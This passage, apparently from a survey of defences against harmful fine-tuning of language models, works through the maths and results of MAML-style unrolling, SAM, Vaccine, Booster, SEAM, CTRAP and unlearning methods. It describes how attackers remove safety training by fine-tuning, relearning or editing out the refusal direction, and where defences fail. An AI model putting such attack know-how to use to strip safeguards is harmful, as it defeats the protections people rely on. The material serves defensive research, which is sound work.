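A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows how much the two gradients can differ. The attacker's loss is $\tfrac12\big((x-1)^2+9(y-1)^2\big)$, which is lowest when both weights are 1 and curves nine times as strongly in $y$ as in $x$. The defender's loss is $\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$. The released model's weights are $(0,0)$, and the attacker takes ten steps of size 0.1.

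Each step multiplies the remaining distance to the attacker's target by 0.9 in $x$ and by 0.1 in $y$. After ten steps the weights are at $(0.651, 1.000)$. The gradient of the defender's loss at any point equals that point's coordinates, so the first-order gradient is also $(0.651, 1.000)$. The exact gradient is the first-order gradient multiplied by $0.9^{10}=0.349$ in $x$ and by $0.1^{10}$ in $y$, which is about $(0.227, 0.000)$. The two gradients are 57 degrees apart, and the first-order gradient is about five times as long.

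The curvature along $y$ is high, so the attack ends at nearly the same value of $y$ from any reasonable start. To hold $y$ at zero after the attack, the defender would have to release a model with $y$ near minus 10 billion. Along $x$, moving the start by 1 still moves the end point by 0.349. Most of the first-order step goes into changing $y$, which has almost no effect after the attack. A small step in the first-order direction therefore lowers the loss after the attack by only 55% as much as a step of the same length in the exact direction.

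| Inner steps | First-order gradient | Exact gradient | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.100, 0.900) | (0.090, 0.090) | 39° |
| 3 | (0.271, 0.999) | (0.198, 0.001) | 75° |
| 10 | (0.651, 1.000) | (0.227, 0.000) | 57° |
| 50 | (0.995, 1.000) | (0.005, 0.000) | 45° |

As the attack gets longer, the exact gradient shrinks towards zero because the starting weights have less and less influence on the result. The first-order gradient approaches $(1,1)$ instead, so a defender using it would keep making large changes to the weights with almost no effect on the attacked model.

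Danskin's theorem doesn't justify dropping the interaction term here, because the two sides have different losses. If the defender's loss were the negative of the attacker's, the first-order gradient after ten steps would be $(0.349,0.000)$ and the exact one $(0.122,0.000)$, which point the same way. The attacker would have finished optimising $y$, so the shared loss would have almost no slope in $y$. When the losses differ, the defender's loss can be steepest in the directions where the attack has converged.

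The exact gradient also has problems, because the product of Jacobians can become very large and change sharply with small changes in the weights. The attacker's loss in this example is a simple bowl, but a neural network's loss also curves downwards in some directions. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of $-5$, each Jacobian multiplies by 1.5, and ten of them multiply by about 58. Steps that overshoot also make the product grow, since a curvature of 25 gives a factor of $-1.5$ per step.

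### MAML and first-order MAML

The product of Jacobians is best known from MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017 to help a model adapt to new tasks. The outer loop draws several tasks, adapts a copy of the model to each, and uses the exact gradient to improve the shared starting weights.

*PERK* (Chen, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to long documents. Its inner loop fine-tunes a language model on the text of a document, and its outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that the fine-tuned model can answer questions about the document without seeing it again. Tamirisa and colleagues use the same method for the opposite purpose, to defend against harmful fine-tuning. Their inner loop trains on harmful data, and their outer loss is low when the attack fails.

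First-order MAML drops all the Jacobians. With a single task, this needn't change the final weights, because the full and first-order gradients are zero at the same weights as long as the product of the Jacobians is invertible. With several tasks, the two methods can converge to different weights. Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and two tasks with losses $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and $\tfrac92(w+1)^2$. After one inner step of size 0.1 on each task, the gradients at the updated weights are $0.9(w-1)$ and $0.9(w+1)$. They cancel at $w=0$, so first-order MAML stops there.

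The exact method multiplies these gradients by 0.9 and 0.1 before adding them. It stops at $w=0.8$, closer to the task that adapts slowly, because the inner step covers 90% of the distance to the other task. The total loss after adaptation is 0.16 there, compared with 0.45 at $w=0$, where the first-order method stops. The gap between the two stopping points depends heavily on the inner step size. With steps of 0.01, the exact method stops at $-0.768$ and the first-order method at $-0.784$. A defender who trains against several attacks, or who adds a loss for ordinary usefulness, faces the same problem, since the first-order gradient gives each loss the wrong weight.

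Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar proved in 2019 that this weakness is general. For smooth non-convex losses, MAML can bring the gradient of its objective as close to zero as desired, while first-order MAML in general cannot. They also proposed Hessian-free MAML, which estimates the Hessian-vector products from differences between gradients and keeps MAML's guarantee. Their theorems concern meta-learning, where the inner and outer steps are both meant to lower the loss on the same task, so they don't cover an attacker and a defender with conflicting goals.

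Reptile, another simplification of MAML, adapts a copy of the model and then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the adapted ones, $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta(\theta_K-\theta)$, with no separate outer gradient. This makes sense when adaptation is the aim, but against an attacker it would do harm, because it moves the model towards the weights the attacker wants. Moving away from the attacked weights would match the first-order step in the two-weight example, but only because the released model there is at the minimum of the defender's loss.

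### Keeping only the last few Jacobians

Truncated unrolling runs the whole attack but differentiates only through its last $T$ steps. Chen and colleagues use it to train PERK, and they also confine the inner updates to an adapter so that there are fewer weights to differentiate. They describe the resulting outer gradients as slightly less accurate. In the two-weight example, the loss of accuracy is mostly in the length of the gradient:

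| Jacobians kept, out of ten | Gradient | Angle to the exact gradient | Length relative to the exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first-order) | (0.651, 1.000) | 57° | 5.3 |
| 1 | (0.586, 0.100) | 10° | 2.6 |
| 2 | (0.528, 0.010) | 1° | 2.3 |
| 5 | (0.385, 0.000) | 0° | 1.7 |
| 10 (exact) | (0.227, 0.000) | 0° | 1.0 |

Including a single Jacobian factor removes most of the error in the gradient's direction, because it cuts the high-curvature part by 90%. The low-curvature directions need many more factors, and leaving those factors out makes the gradient too long. A smaller outer step easily corrects the length if the defender has only one loss, but not if the defender adds this gradient to others.

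The example favours truncation because its curvature stays the same throughout the attack, whereas in a language model the early steps may have quite different Hessians from the late ones. PERK's results suggest that truncated gradients can be good enough to train with. On questions that required reading several documents, PERK beat ordinary fine-tuning by 20 percentage points for a model with 0.5 billion weights and by 15 points for one with 7 billion. That comparison doesn't measure how truncation affected accuracy, because the baseline had no inner loop. PERK's inner steps also use AdamW, which rescales each gradient using past ones, so their Jacobians are more complicated than $I-\alpha H_k$.

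### Differentiating the solution instead of the steps

If the attacker reaches an optimum, the route there no longer matters. At an unconstrained optimum $\delta^*$, the gradient $\nabla_\delta L_{\text{att}}$ is zero, and it has to stay zero when the weights change slightly and the optimum moves with them. Differentiating this condition gives the outer gradient without any record of the steps:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{def}}-\nabla^2_{\theta\delta}L_{\text{att}}\,\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}L_{\text{att}}\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_\delta L_{\text{def}}.$$

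This method is called implicit differentiation. In the earlier example with different losses, the attacker maximised $wd-d^2$ and the defender minimised $\tfrac12(w-1)^2+d$. The first-order gradient at $w=1$ was zero, but the correct gradient was 0.5. The attacker's loss, $d^2-wd$, has a mixed derivative of $-1$ and a second derivative in $d$ of 2, so the formula gives the correct gradient, $0-(-1)\times\tfrac12\times1=0.5$.

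Implicit differentiation requires an invertible Hessian, and applying the inverse means solving a large system of equations, usually with repeated Hessian-vector products. It can also give the wrong gradient for harmful fine-tuning. The attacker starts from the released weights, but these weights don't appear in the attacker's loss, so the mixed derivative is zero and the formula implies that the starting point has no effect. This is wrong for an attacker who stops after a few hundred steps, although it would be right if they trained to convergence on a loss with a single minimum.

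Implicit MAML avoids this by adding a penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\|\delta\|^2$ to the inner loss, where $\delta$ is the displacement from the starting weights. The starting weights then affect the solution no matter how long the search runs. With $\lambda=1$ in the two-weight example, the attacker stops at $(0.5,0.9)$ and the outer gradient is $(0.25,0.09)$, so the direction of high curvature again has little influence. However, this is the gradient for an attacker who wants to stay near the released weights, and a real attacker does not care how far the weights move.

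### Replacing the inner problem with a penalty

A penalty can also remove the need for second derivatives. The defender replaces the requirement that the attacker be at its optimum with a charge for being away from it:

$$\min_{\theta,\delta}\; L_{\text{def}}(\theta,\delta)+\lambda\Big(L_{\text{att}}(\theta,\delta)-\min_{\delta'}L_{\text{att}}(\theta,\delta')\Big).$$

For fixed weights, let $\delta_\lambda$ minimise this penalised objective, and let $\delta^*$ be the attacker's own optimum. The outer gradient is then

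$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{def}}(\theta,\delta_\lambda)+\lambda\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{att}}(\theta,\delta_\lambda)-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{att}}(\theta,\delta^*)\big),$$

which contains only first derivatives. In the one-weight example with $\lambda=10$, the attacker's optimum is $d=0.5$ and the penalised optimum is $d=0.45$. The derivative of $d^2-wd$ with respect to $w$ is $-d$, so the bracket is 0.05, and multiplying by 10 gives the correct gradient of 0.5. The method has to run two searches instead of one, and for more complicated losses it becomes accurate only as $\lambda$ grows.

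Guarantees for this approach depend on the shape of the inner loss. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* that existing proofs usually assume either that this loss is strongly convex or that its gradient can be small only when the loss is close to its minimum. Reinforcement learning generally satisfies neither assumption.

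They restore the second condition by adding a reward for randomness to the inner problem and then gradually removing it. Their method provably converges, but the bound on the number of samples grows as $\varepsilon^{-10}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target for the squared gradient. If the reward stays fixed, the bound grows as $\varepsilon^{-3}$, but the method then solves a different problem. The inner loss in harmful fine-tuning of a language model is also non-convex and isn't guaranteed to meet these conditions.

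Asif and Amiri (2025), in *OFMU*, use a different penalty for unlearning. There is no attacker here: the inner problem is to forget certain data, and the outer problem is to keep the model useful. The inner objective is

$$\Phi(\theta)=L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)-\beta\cos\big(\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta),\nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\big),$$

which is high when the model predicts the unwanted data badly and when the gradients for forgetting and retaining don't point the same way. Asif and Amiri replace the requirement that $\theta$ maximise $\Phi$ with a penalty on its gradient:

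$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla\Phi(\theta)\|^2.$$

Each round of OFMU typically takes 5 or 10 steps uphill on $\Phi$, then one step down on the penalised loss, and $\rho$ increases from round to round. OFMU doesn't differentiate through the uphill steps, but it needs second derivatives of $\Phi$ because the gradient of the penalty is $2\rho\nabla^2\Phi\,\nabla\Phi$. Since $\Phi$ already contains gradients, this product involves third derivatives of the original losses.

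The penalty is also zero at a minimum of $\Phi$, where the model has forgotten nothing. Asif and Amiri rely on the uphill steps to steer the model towards maxima. Their convergence result for those steps assumes that $\Phi$ is convex, but a convex function that has a maximum over all possible weights must be constant, so the result covers no interesting case. Their result for non-convex functions guarantees only that the gradient of the penalised loss shrinks to a level that depends on the noise in the training batches.

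OFMU's experiments support it better than its theory does. On TOFU, a benchmark that asks a model to forget invented authors, Asif and Amiri trained Llama 2 7B to forget 5% of the data. OFMU scored 0.14 for forgetting and 0.65 for usefulness. Negative preference optimisation, the strongest rival at forgetting, scored 0.09 and 0.53. A model retrained without the data scored 1.00 and 0.63, so OFMU kept the model useful but fell far short on forgetting. With 10% of the data to forget, OFMU and negative preference optimisation tied on forgetting at 0.42, and OFMU was more useful, at 0.61 compared with 0.54. These scores compare whole methods, so they don't show how much the penalty contributed.

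### Estimating second derivatives from gradients

A Hessian-vector product describes how the gradient changes when the weights move in the direction $v$. One can therefore estimate it by moving the weights a short distance $r$ each way and comparing the gradients:

$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla L(\theta+rv)-\nabla L(\theta-rv)}{2r}.$$

This is a central difference. A forward difference moves the weights in only one direction and compares the gradient there with the gradient at $\theta$, which is often already available. The forward difference's error is usually proportional to $r$, while the central difference's error is proportional to $r^2$.

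A shift $r$ that is too small can be as harmful as one that is too large. For the loss $w^3/6$ at $w=1$, the second derivative is 1. A forward difference gives 1.05 with $r=0.1$ and 1.0005 with $r=0.001$. But if the computer rounds gradients to three decimal places, $r=0.0001$ gives zero, because both gradients round to 0.500. Rounding matters for language models because they often run at low numerical precision.

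*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, July 2026) used central differences to train Llama 2 7B on preference data with some wrong labels. A small network gives each example a weight. The inner step updates the language model with the weighted examples, and the outer step adjusts the small network so that the updated model makes consistent choices when a prompt is reworded.

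Because the example weights enter the inner step linearly, computing the outer gradient only requires measuring how much each example's loss changes along the outer gradient's direction. Evaluating the losses twice, with the model parameters shifted forwards and then backwards along that direction, gives this change for every example in the batch. Qu and colleagues shift only the adapter parameters, which reduces the computation further.

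With 20% of the labels flipped in a summarisation dataset, the small network gave correct examples an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33. With 40% flipped in a dialogue dataset, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished the two groups. On summaries with 30% of labels flipped, weights from a fixed formula, which uses no outer gradient, won 61.5% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, while the learned weights won 61.1%. At 40%, the fixed formula won 49.4% and the learned weights 61.1%. The approximation is evidently practical at this scale, though label noise doesn't adapt to the defender as an attacker does.

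### A direct comparison on translation

The clearest test of the interaction term itself comes from Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*. Their method, SALT (Stackelberg adversarial regularisation), perturbs word embeddings to make a model's predictions change as much as possible. If $\ell(\delta,\theta)$ is the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the perturbation, SALT minimises the ordinary loss $L(\theta)$ plus $\lambda\,\ell(\delta_K(\theta),\theta)$, where $\delta_K(\theta)$ is the result of $K$ steps of projected gradient ascent. Its gradient is

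$$\nabla_\theta L+\lambda\,\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\theta}+\underbrace{\lambda\Big(\frac{\partial\delta_K}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\delta}}_{\text{interaction term}}.$$

SMART, an earlier method, uses the same kind of penalty without the interaction term. The table shows BLEU scores averaged over three runs. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

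| Training | English to Vietnamese | German to English | French to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.3 | 34.7 | 38.2 |
| SMART | 31.5 | 35.5 | 38.9 |
| SALT | 32.8 | 36.8 | 39.7 |

SALT scored 0.8 to 1.3 points higher than SMART on these small datasets. On a dataset of 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, SALT scored 29.6 and SMART 29.1. On the GLUE development data, SALT averaged 84.5 and SMART 83.8.

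In SALT, the attacker and the penalty share the same loss, so Danskin's theorem would make the interaction term unnecessary if the inner search were thorough. But Zuo and colleagues keep the search short because stronger perturbations tend to reduce accuracy on ordinary text, and they found that one or two steps were enough. The interaction term therefore gives SALT the correct gradient for a weak attacker.

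A given perturbation changes a more sensitive model's predictions more, and the model's steeper gradient also leads the attacker to a larger perturbation. The interaction term changes training by including this second effect in the gradient. For example, suppose the penalty for a single perturbation $d$ is $\tfrac12sd^2$, where $s$ is the model's sensitivity. If $s=1$ and $d$ starts at 0.1, one gradient step of size 1 increases $d$ to 0.2. The direct slope of the penalty with respect to $s$ is then 0.02, and the interaction term adds another 0.02.

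SMART could get the same gradient in this example by doubling $\lambda$, so part of SALT's gain might come from a stronger penalty. This explanation is less likely because SMART's scores fell steadily when Zuo and colleagues raised the perturbation radius from 0.01 to 0.5 on the German–English data, while SALT's held up over a wide range. But SMART also limits how far the model's predictions move during each stage of training, and SALT doesn't, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the interaction term.

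SALT's experiments measured generalisation to ordinary new text rather than safety. The only robustness check used questions that people had written to fool earlier models, not attacks aimed at the trained models. BERT answered 46.8% of the development questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, 47.8% with SMART and 49.3% with SALT.

It is also uncertain whether the benefit would extend to attacks on the weights. Earlier researchers unrolled the inner steps of generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other, with mixed results. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to noise from differentiating through updates to a whole network, and expect SALT to do better because embeddings have far fewer dimensions. Harmful fine-tuning updates the network's weights, so unrolling it could bring back the same noise.

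### Setting harmful and benign gradients against each other

SEAM, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, uses second derivatives without simulating an attack. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, train a model so that learning from harmful data damages its general abilities. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient on benign ones. One step of harmful fine-tuning changes the benign loss $L_b$ as follows:

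$$L_b(\theta-\alpha g_a)\approx L_b(\theta)-\alpha\,g_a^\top g_b.$$

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, $g_a^\top g_b$ is negative and the attack makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM therefore minimises their cosine similarity, $c=\cos(g_a,g_b)$. It also adds a term that raises the loss on harmful answers, so that the attacker needs more steps and damages the model more along the way. Another term trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

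The gradient of $c$ contains the Hessians of both losses. Write $\bar g_a$ and $\bar g_b$ for the gradients scaled to length 1. Wang and colleagues estimate the gradient of $c$ with forward differences:

$$\frac1r\left(\frac{g_b\big(\theta+r(\bar g_a-c\,\bar g_b)\big)-g_b(\theta)}{\|g_b(\theta)\|}+\frac{g_a\big(\theta+r(\bar g_b-c\,\bar g_a)\big)-g_a(\theta)}{\|g_a(\theta)\|}\right).$$

Each shift is the part of one gradient that lies at right angles to the other. Moving along a gradient's own direction would mainly reveal how its length changes, which doesn't affect the cosine. The whole estimate takes four gradient calculations, two at the current weights and two at shifted ones. Its error is at most

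$$\frac r2\left(\frac{C_a}{\|g_a(\theta)\|}+\frac{C_b}{\|g_b(\theta)\|}\right)+O(r^2),$$

where $C_a$ and $C_b$ bound how quickly the two Hessians change near $\theta$. The bound is looser when either gradient is short, as the benign gradient may be in a well-trained model. It also assumes exact arithmetic. In tests that used only the cosine term, a shift of $10^{-6}$ or of $10^{-2}$ and above either damaged the model before any attack or weakened its self-destruction. Wang and colleagues settled on $10^{-3}$.

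The main experiments used Llama 2 7B and attacks of 250 steps on 1,000 harmful examples. The harmfulness score is a classifier's average rating of the answers, and the general score is the average accuracy on four standard tests. Before the attack, SEAM's general score was 50.8%, compared with 51.6% for the undefended model. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General score, undefended | General score, SEAM |
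|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 2.6% | 51.7% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 3.1% | 50.6% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4% | 5.5% | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 26.6% |

Weak attacks left the SEAM model safe and mostly intact, while strong ones reduced its answers to strings of unconnected words. Without the cosine term, attacks hardly changed the general score, so the opposed gradients cause the collapse. Fine-tuning on harmless tasks still worked about as well as before. Attempts to repair a collapsed model with 10,000 examples and 50 passes through the data raised its general score by little more than a point.

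Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%. None of their main attacks compromised Llama 2, but some of their other attacks did compromise models. One left the 3-billion-weight Llama 3 model with a harmfulness of 17.5% and a general score of 40.4%, and another left the 8-billion-weight model at 12.6% and 35.5%. A weak attack on Llama 2 using types of harm that SEAM hadn't trained on reached 11.7% and 49.7%. SEAM still helped in all three cases, because the undefended models were far more harmful under the same attacks.

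The attacker can also avoid much of the collapse by including benign data, because training on benign examples helps restore the model's general competence. When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest benign, SEAM's general score remained at 50.8%. Its harmfulness was 9.5%, just under the threshold, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. Since SEAM's general performance didn't collapse, the protection must come from its resistance to learning harmful answers.

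SEAM gave almost no protection against an attack that edits the weights directly to remove the internal direction associated with refusals. The attack succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM and 99% against the original model. It doesn't follow the gradient of the harmful data, so opposing that gradient doesn't hinder it. Further training on 500 examples with more varied refusals lowered the attack's success rate to 36%.

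## Perturbing the weights with one look-ahead step

SEAM shifts the weights slightly to estimate second derivatives. Other defences use a similar shift to imitate harmful fine-tuning. They move the model's weights or activations one step in a damaging direction, measure a loss there and use the result to update the original weights. Each update needs only one or two more gradient calculations than ordinary training. These defences have reduced the harm from short attacks, but the protection usually wears off when the attacker trains for longer.

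### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, designed SAM to make image classifiers more accurate on new images, with no attacker in mind. Earlier work had linked good generalisation to a training loss that is flat around the final weights. SAM therefore minimises the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the weights:

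$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho} L(w+\delta).$$

Foret and colleagues support this objective by proving that, with high probability, the loss on new data is at most the worst-case training loss plus a term that grows with $\|w\|_2^2/\rho^2$. The proof assumes that adding random noise to the weights does not lower the loss on new data. In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022), Andriushchenko and Flammarion consider the bound and the appeal to flatter minima an incomplete explanation of SAM's success.

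SAM approximates the inner maximum with the one-step Euclidean attack, here applied to the weights:

$$\hat\delta=\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad g=\nabla L(w).$$

Each update computes $g$, moves the weights to $w+\hat\delta$, computes a second gradient there and applies it to the original $w$. This leaves out the interaction term, which for the Euclidean step is

$$\frac{\rho}{\|g\|_2}\,H\,\big(I-\hat g\hat g^\top\big)\,\nabla L(w+\hat\delta),$$

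where $H$ is the Hessian at $w$ and $\hat g$ is $g$ scaled to length 1. The matrix in brackets removes the part of the second gradient that lies along $g$. Since the second gradient is roughly $g+\rho H\hat g$, the remainder is proportional to $\rho$ and the whole term to $\rho^2$. SAM thus accounts for curvature even without the term, because $g+\rho H\hat g$ is the gradient of $L+\rho\|\nabla L\|_2$. But the term is divided by $\|g\|_2$, so it can become large as training converges.

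For the loss $\tfrac12(x^2+4y^2)$ and a perturbation radius of 0.5, the gradient at $(3,1)$ is $(3,4)$, the perturbation is $(0.3,0.4)$ and the second gradient is $(3.3,5.6)$. The omitted term is $(-0.06,0.17)$, less than 3% as long as the second gradient. At $(0.03,0.01)$, close to the minimum, the perturbation is the same and the second gradient is $(0.33,1.64)$. The omitted term is now $(-5.8,17.3)$, about eleven times as long as the second gradient.

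The worst perturbation at that point is almost exactly along $y$, so by Danskin's theorem the correct gradient is $(0.04,2.04)$. Adding the extra term would make SAM's first-order gradient less accurate in both length and direction. The term makes the gradient exact only for the one-step perturbation, which is far from the worst case near the minimum.

Foret and colleagues compared the two gradients on CIFAR10 and found that the two pointed in nearly the same direction during the first half of training but diverged near convergence. The model trained without the term had the lower test error, for reasons Foret and colleagues call unclear. The example of the two-weight bowl suggests one possible reason, though a deep network is much more complicated.

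Taking more inner steps also made little difference to test error. Near the end of training on CIFAR-10, five steps reached a maximum loss about 3% higher than one step did, but the test error was 2.77% in both cases. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, five steps lowered the error slightly, from 16.72% to 16.60%. One step already gave a clear gain over ordinary training, reducing the test error from 2.2% to 1.6% in the best WideResNet runs on CIFAR-10. In a separate test, random perturbations of the weights gave lower accuracy than SAM's, so the direction of the step mattered.

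### Raising the defender's own loss

Safety researchers reused SAM's calculation but changed the loss or where the perturbation is applied. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) perturb the activations after each layer, which they call hidden embeddings. They had noticed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data makes these activations drift, and that they drift more as the share of harmful data grows. If fine-tuning changes a layer's matrix by $\Delta W$, the layer's output for an input $x$ shifts by $\Delta W\,x$, so perturbing the activations can imitate a later change in the weights.

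Vaccine's objective is

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|(\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_N)\|_2\le\rho}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[L(w,x,y;\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_N)\big],$$

where $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is a safe answer and $\epsilon_l$ is added to the output $e_l$ of layer $l$. All $N$ layers share one budget, so the perturbation at layer $l$ is

$$\epsilon_l=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l}L}{\|(\nabla_{e_1}L,\dots,\nabla_{e_N}L)\|_2}.$$

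The first pass computes the gradients with respect to the activations. The second pass adds the perturbations and computes the weight gradient for the update. This update ignores how the perturbations depend on the weights. The linear approximation also ignores how a perturbation in an early layer changes the effect of one in a later layer.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B on film reviews mixed with harmful examples. When 5% of the data was harmful, the model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers 52.6% of the time and the model trained with Vaccine 42.8%, while their accuracy on the reviews was 94.8% and 93.0%. Part of the gap in harmful answers was present without any harmful data, since the rates were 48.6% and 42.4% after fine-tuning on harmless data alone. With 20% harmful data the rates were 60.0% and 56.6%, so the Vaccine model's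 rate rose more from its harmless baseline than the ordinary model's did.

The direction of the perturbation mattered. In one comparison, the rate of harmful answers was 7 points lower with gradient-based perturbations than with random noise, and accuracy on the reviews was almost 20 points higher.

Vulnerability-aware alignment (VAA) perturbs the model's weights. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) explains that VAA first runs a trial of harmful fine-tuning to find out which safety examples the model forgets. VAA then trains the model with SAM-style perturbations, giving more weight to whichever group of examples, forgotten or remembered, the model currently handles worse. It thus has one adversary for the model's weights and another for the importance of the examples, much as WARDEN combines a perturbation with a reweighting of requests.

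Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply SAM to unlearning:

$$\min_\theta\ \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta)\Big]+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The forget loss is low when the model predicts the unwanted texts badly. Each update computes the gradient of this loss at the current weights, moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss, and computes the forget gradient again there. It then adds the gradient of the retain loss at the original weights. The algorithm drops the same Hessian term as SAM.

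Fan and colleagues combined this with negative preference optimisation (NPO), the rival method in the OFMU experiments, and tried four other ways to flatten the forget loss. The table shows Zephyr 7B's accuracy on questions about potentially dangerous biology, where lower is better. In the relearning attacks, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on some of the texts it was supposed to forget.

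| Training | Before relearning | Light relearning | More examples | More passes | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% | 44% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% | 42% |
| NPO with random noise in the weights | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% | 41% |
| NPO with a curvature penalty | 25% | 38% | 57% | 48% | 43% |
| NPO with a gradient-norm penalty | 27% | 39% | 57% | 57% | 45% |
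| NPO with weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% | 46% |

Under the two stronger attacks, plain NPO returned to about the original model's accuracy. SAM resisted each attack best, but relearning with more examples still recovered most of the lost accuracy. The ranking may partly reflect tuning, because SAM and the gradient-norm penalty have nearly the same objective for a small radius, yet their results after more passes differed by 16 points. SAM also kept the unlearned model's accuracy low under GCG-style jailbreaks, to which plain NPO was vulnerable.

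### Following the attacker's gradient

Vaccine and VAA search for changes that raise the loss on refusals, but a real attacker lowers the loss on harmful answers, and the two directions can differ greatly. Suppose that, at the start of an answer, a model has a 90% chance of refusing, a 1% chance of complying and a 9% chance of giving an irrelevant reply. The gradient of the refusal loss with respect to the three logits is $(-0.10,0.01,0.09)$, so a step that raises this loss mainly promotes the irrelevant reply. A gradient step that lowers the attacker's loss goes in the direction $(-0.90,0.99,-0.09)$, about 60 degrees from the first.

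SAM-based unlearning mostly avoids this mismatch. Fan and colleagues assume the attacker's loss is the negative of the forget loss. With NPO, raising the forget loss on a text makes that text more probable, as ordinary fine-tuning on it does. The assumed attacker's loss and the fine-tuning loss differ only in how much weight they give to different texts.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, use the attacker's gradient directly. Let $f$ be the loss on safe answers and $h$ the loss on harmful ones. Booster simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and penalises the resulting fall in $h$:

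$$\min_w\ f(w)+\lambda\big(h(w)-h(w')\big),\qquad w'=w-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|_2}.$$

Each update computes the gradient of $f$ at $w$, the gradient of $h$ at $w$ and the gradient of $h$ at $w'$. It combines them as

$$\nabla f(w)+\lambda\big(\nabla h(w)-\nabla h(w')\big).$$

This treats the Jacobian of $w'$ as the identity, as first-order MAML does. For a short step, the harmful loss falls by about $\alpha\|\nabla h(w)\|_2$, so Booster in effect shrinks the harmful gradient. Because the step has a fixed length, the term omitted by the approximation is proportional to $\alpha^2$. With an ordinary gradient step, the same approximation would give only half of the penalty's gradient, to leading order. But the omitted term also grows as the harmful gradient shrinks, so the approximation becomes less accurate as Booster reduces that gradient.

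The penalty depends on how quickly the harmful loss falls, not on how high it is. It can therefore be small when the model already gives harmful answers a fairly high probability, because the loss has little room to fall. The Booster model started harmful fine-tuning with a lower harmful loss than a model with ordinary safety training, although its loss then fell more slowly. With a very large $\lambda$, the penalty outweighed the loss on safe answers, and the share of harmful answers rose to 77.2%.

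In the main test on Llama 2 7B, Huang and colleagues varied the share of harmful data from zero to 20%. On average, the share of harmful answers was 33.6% after ordinary safety training, 28.2% after Vaccine and 10.9% after Booster. With a dataset five times as large and the same share of harmful data, the rate of harmful answers rose from 3.8% to 50.9% after Booster and from 13.6% to 75.3% after ordinary safety training. These results suggest that Booster's protection weakens as the attack gets longer.

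Longer simulated steps gave worse results. The rate was 4.7% at a step size of 0.01 and 8.3% at 0.1, but 72.4% at 0.5, far worse than the 31.8% without a simulated step. Huang and colleagues suggest that such a long step makes training unstable and no longer resembles real fine-tuning.

CTRAP uses a simulated harmful step to make the model destroy itself. Zloczower and colleagues describe training in which the model should behave normally at its released weights but, after one step on harmful data, should answer ordinary conversations with a fixed error token. The objective has the form

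$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda L_{\text{error}}(\theta'),$$

where $\theta'$ are the weights after the harmful step, $L_{\text{align}}$ covers refusals and general ability, and $L_{\text{error}}$ is low when the model produces the error token. Training first needs the harmful gradient to reach $\theta'$, then the gradient of the error loss there, alongside the gradient of the ordinary loss at $\theta$.

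For a plain gradient step of size $\alpha$, the error loss after the step is approximately

$$L_{\text{error}}(\theta)-\alpha\,g_a^\top g_e,$$

where $g_a$ and $g_e$ are the gradients of the harmful and error losses at $\theta$. The second part rewards weights at which following the harmful gradient also leads towards collapse, which resembles SEAM's opposition of harmful and benign gradients. Its gradient is $-\alpha(H_ag_e+H_eg_a)$, with $H_a$ and $H_e$ the two Hessians. If the outer step treated the harmful step as a constant, it would lose $H_ag_e$, the part that turns the harmful gradient itself towards collapse. The omission is therefore more serious here than in SAM or Booster, where the missing term is proportional to the square of the step length.

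### Fifteen defences in four templates

Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning by how each one represents the attacker in its training objective. They arrive at four templates:

| Template | Objective | Defences |
|---|---|---|
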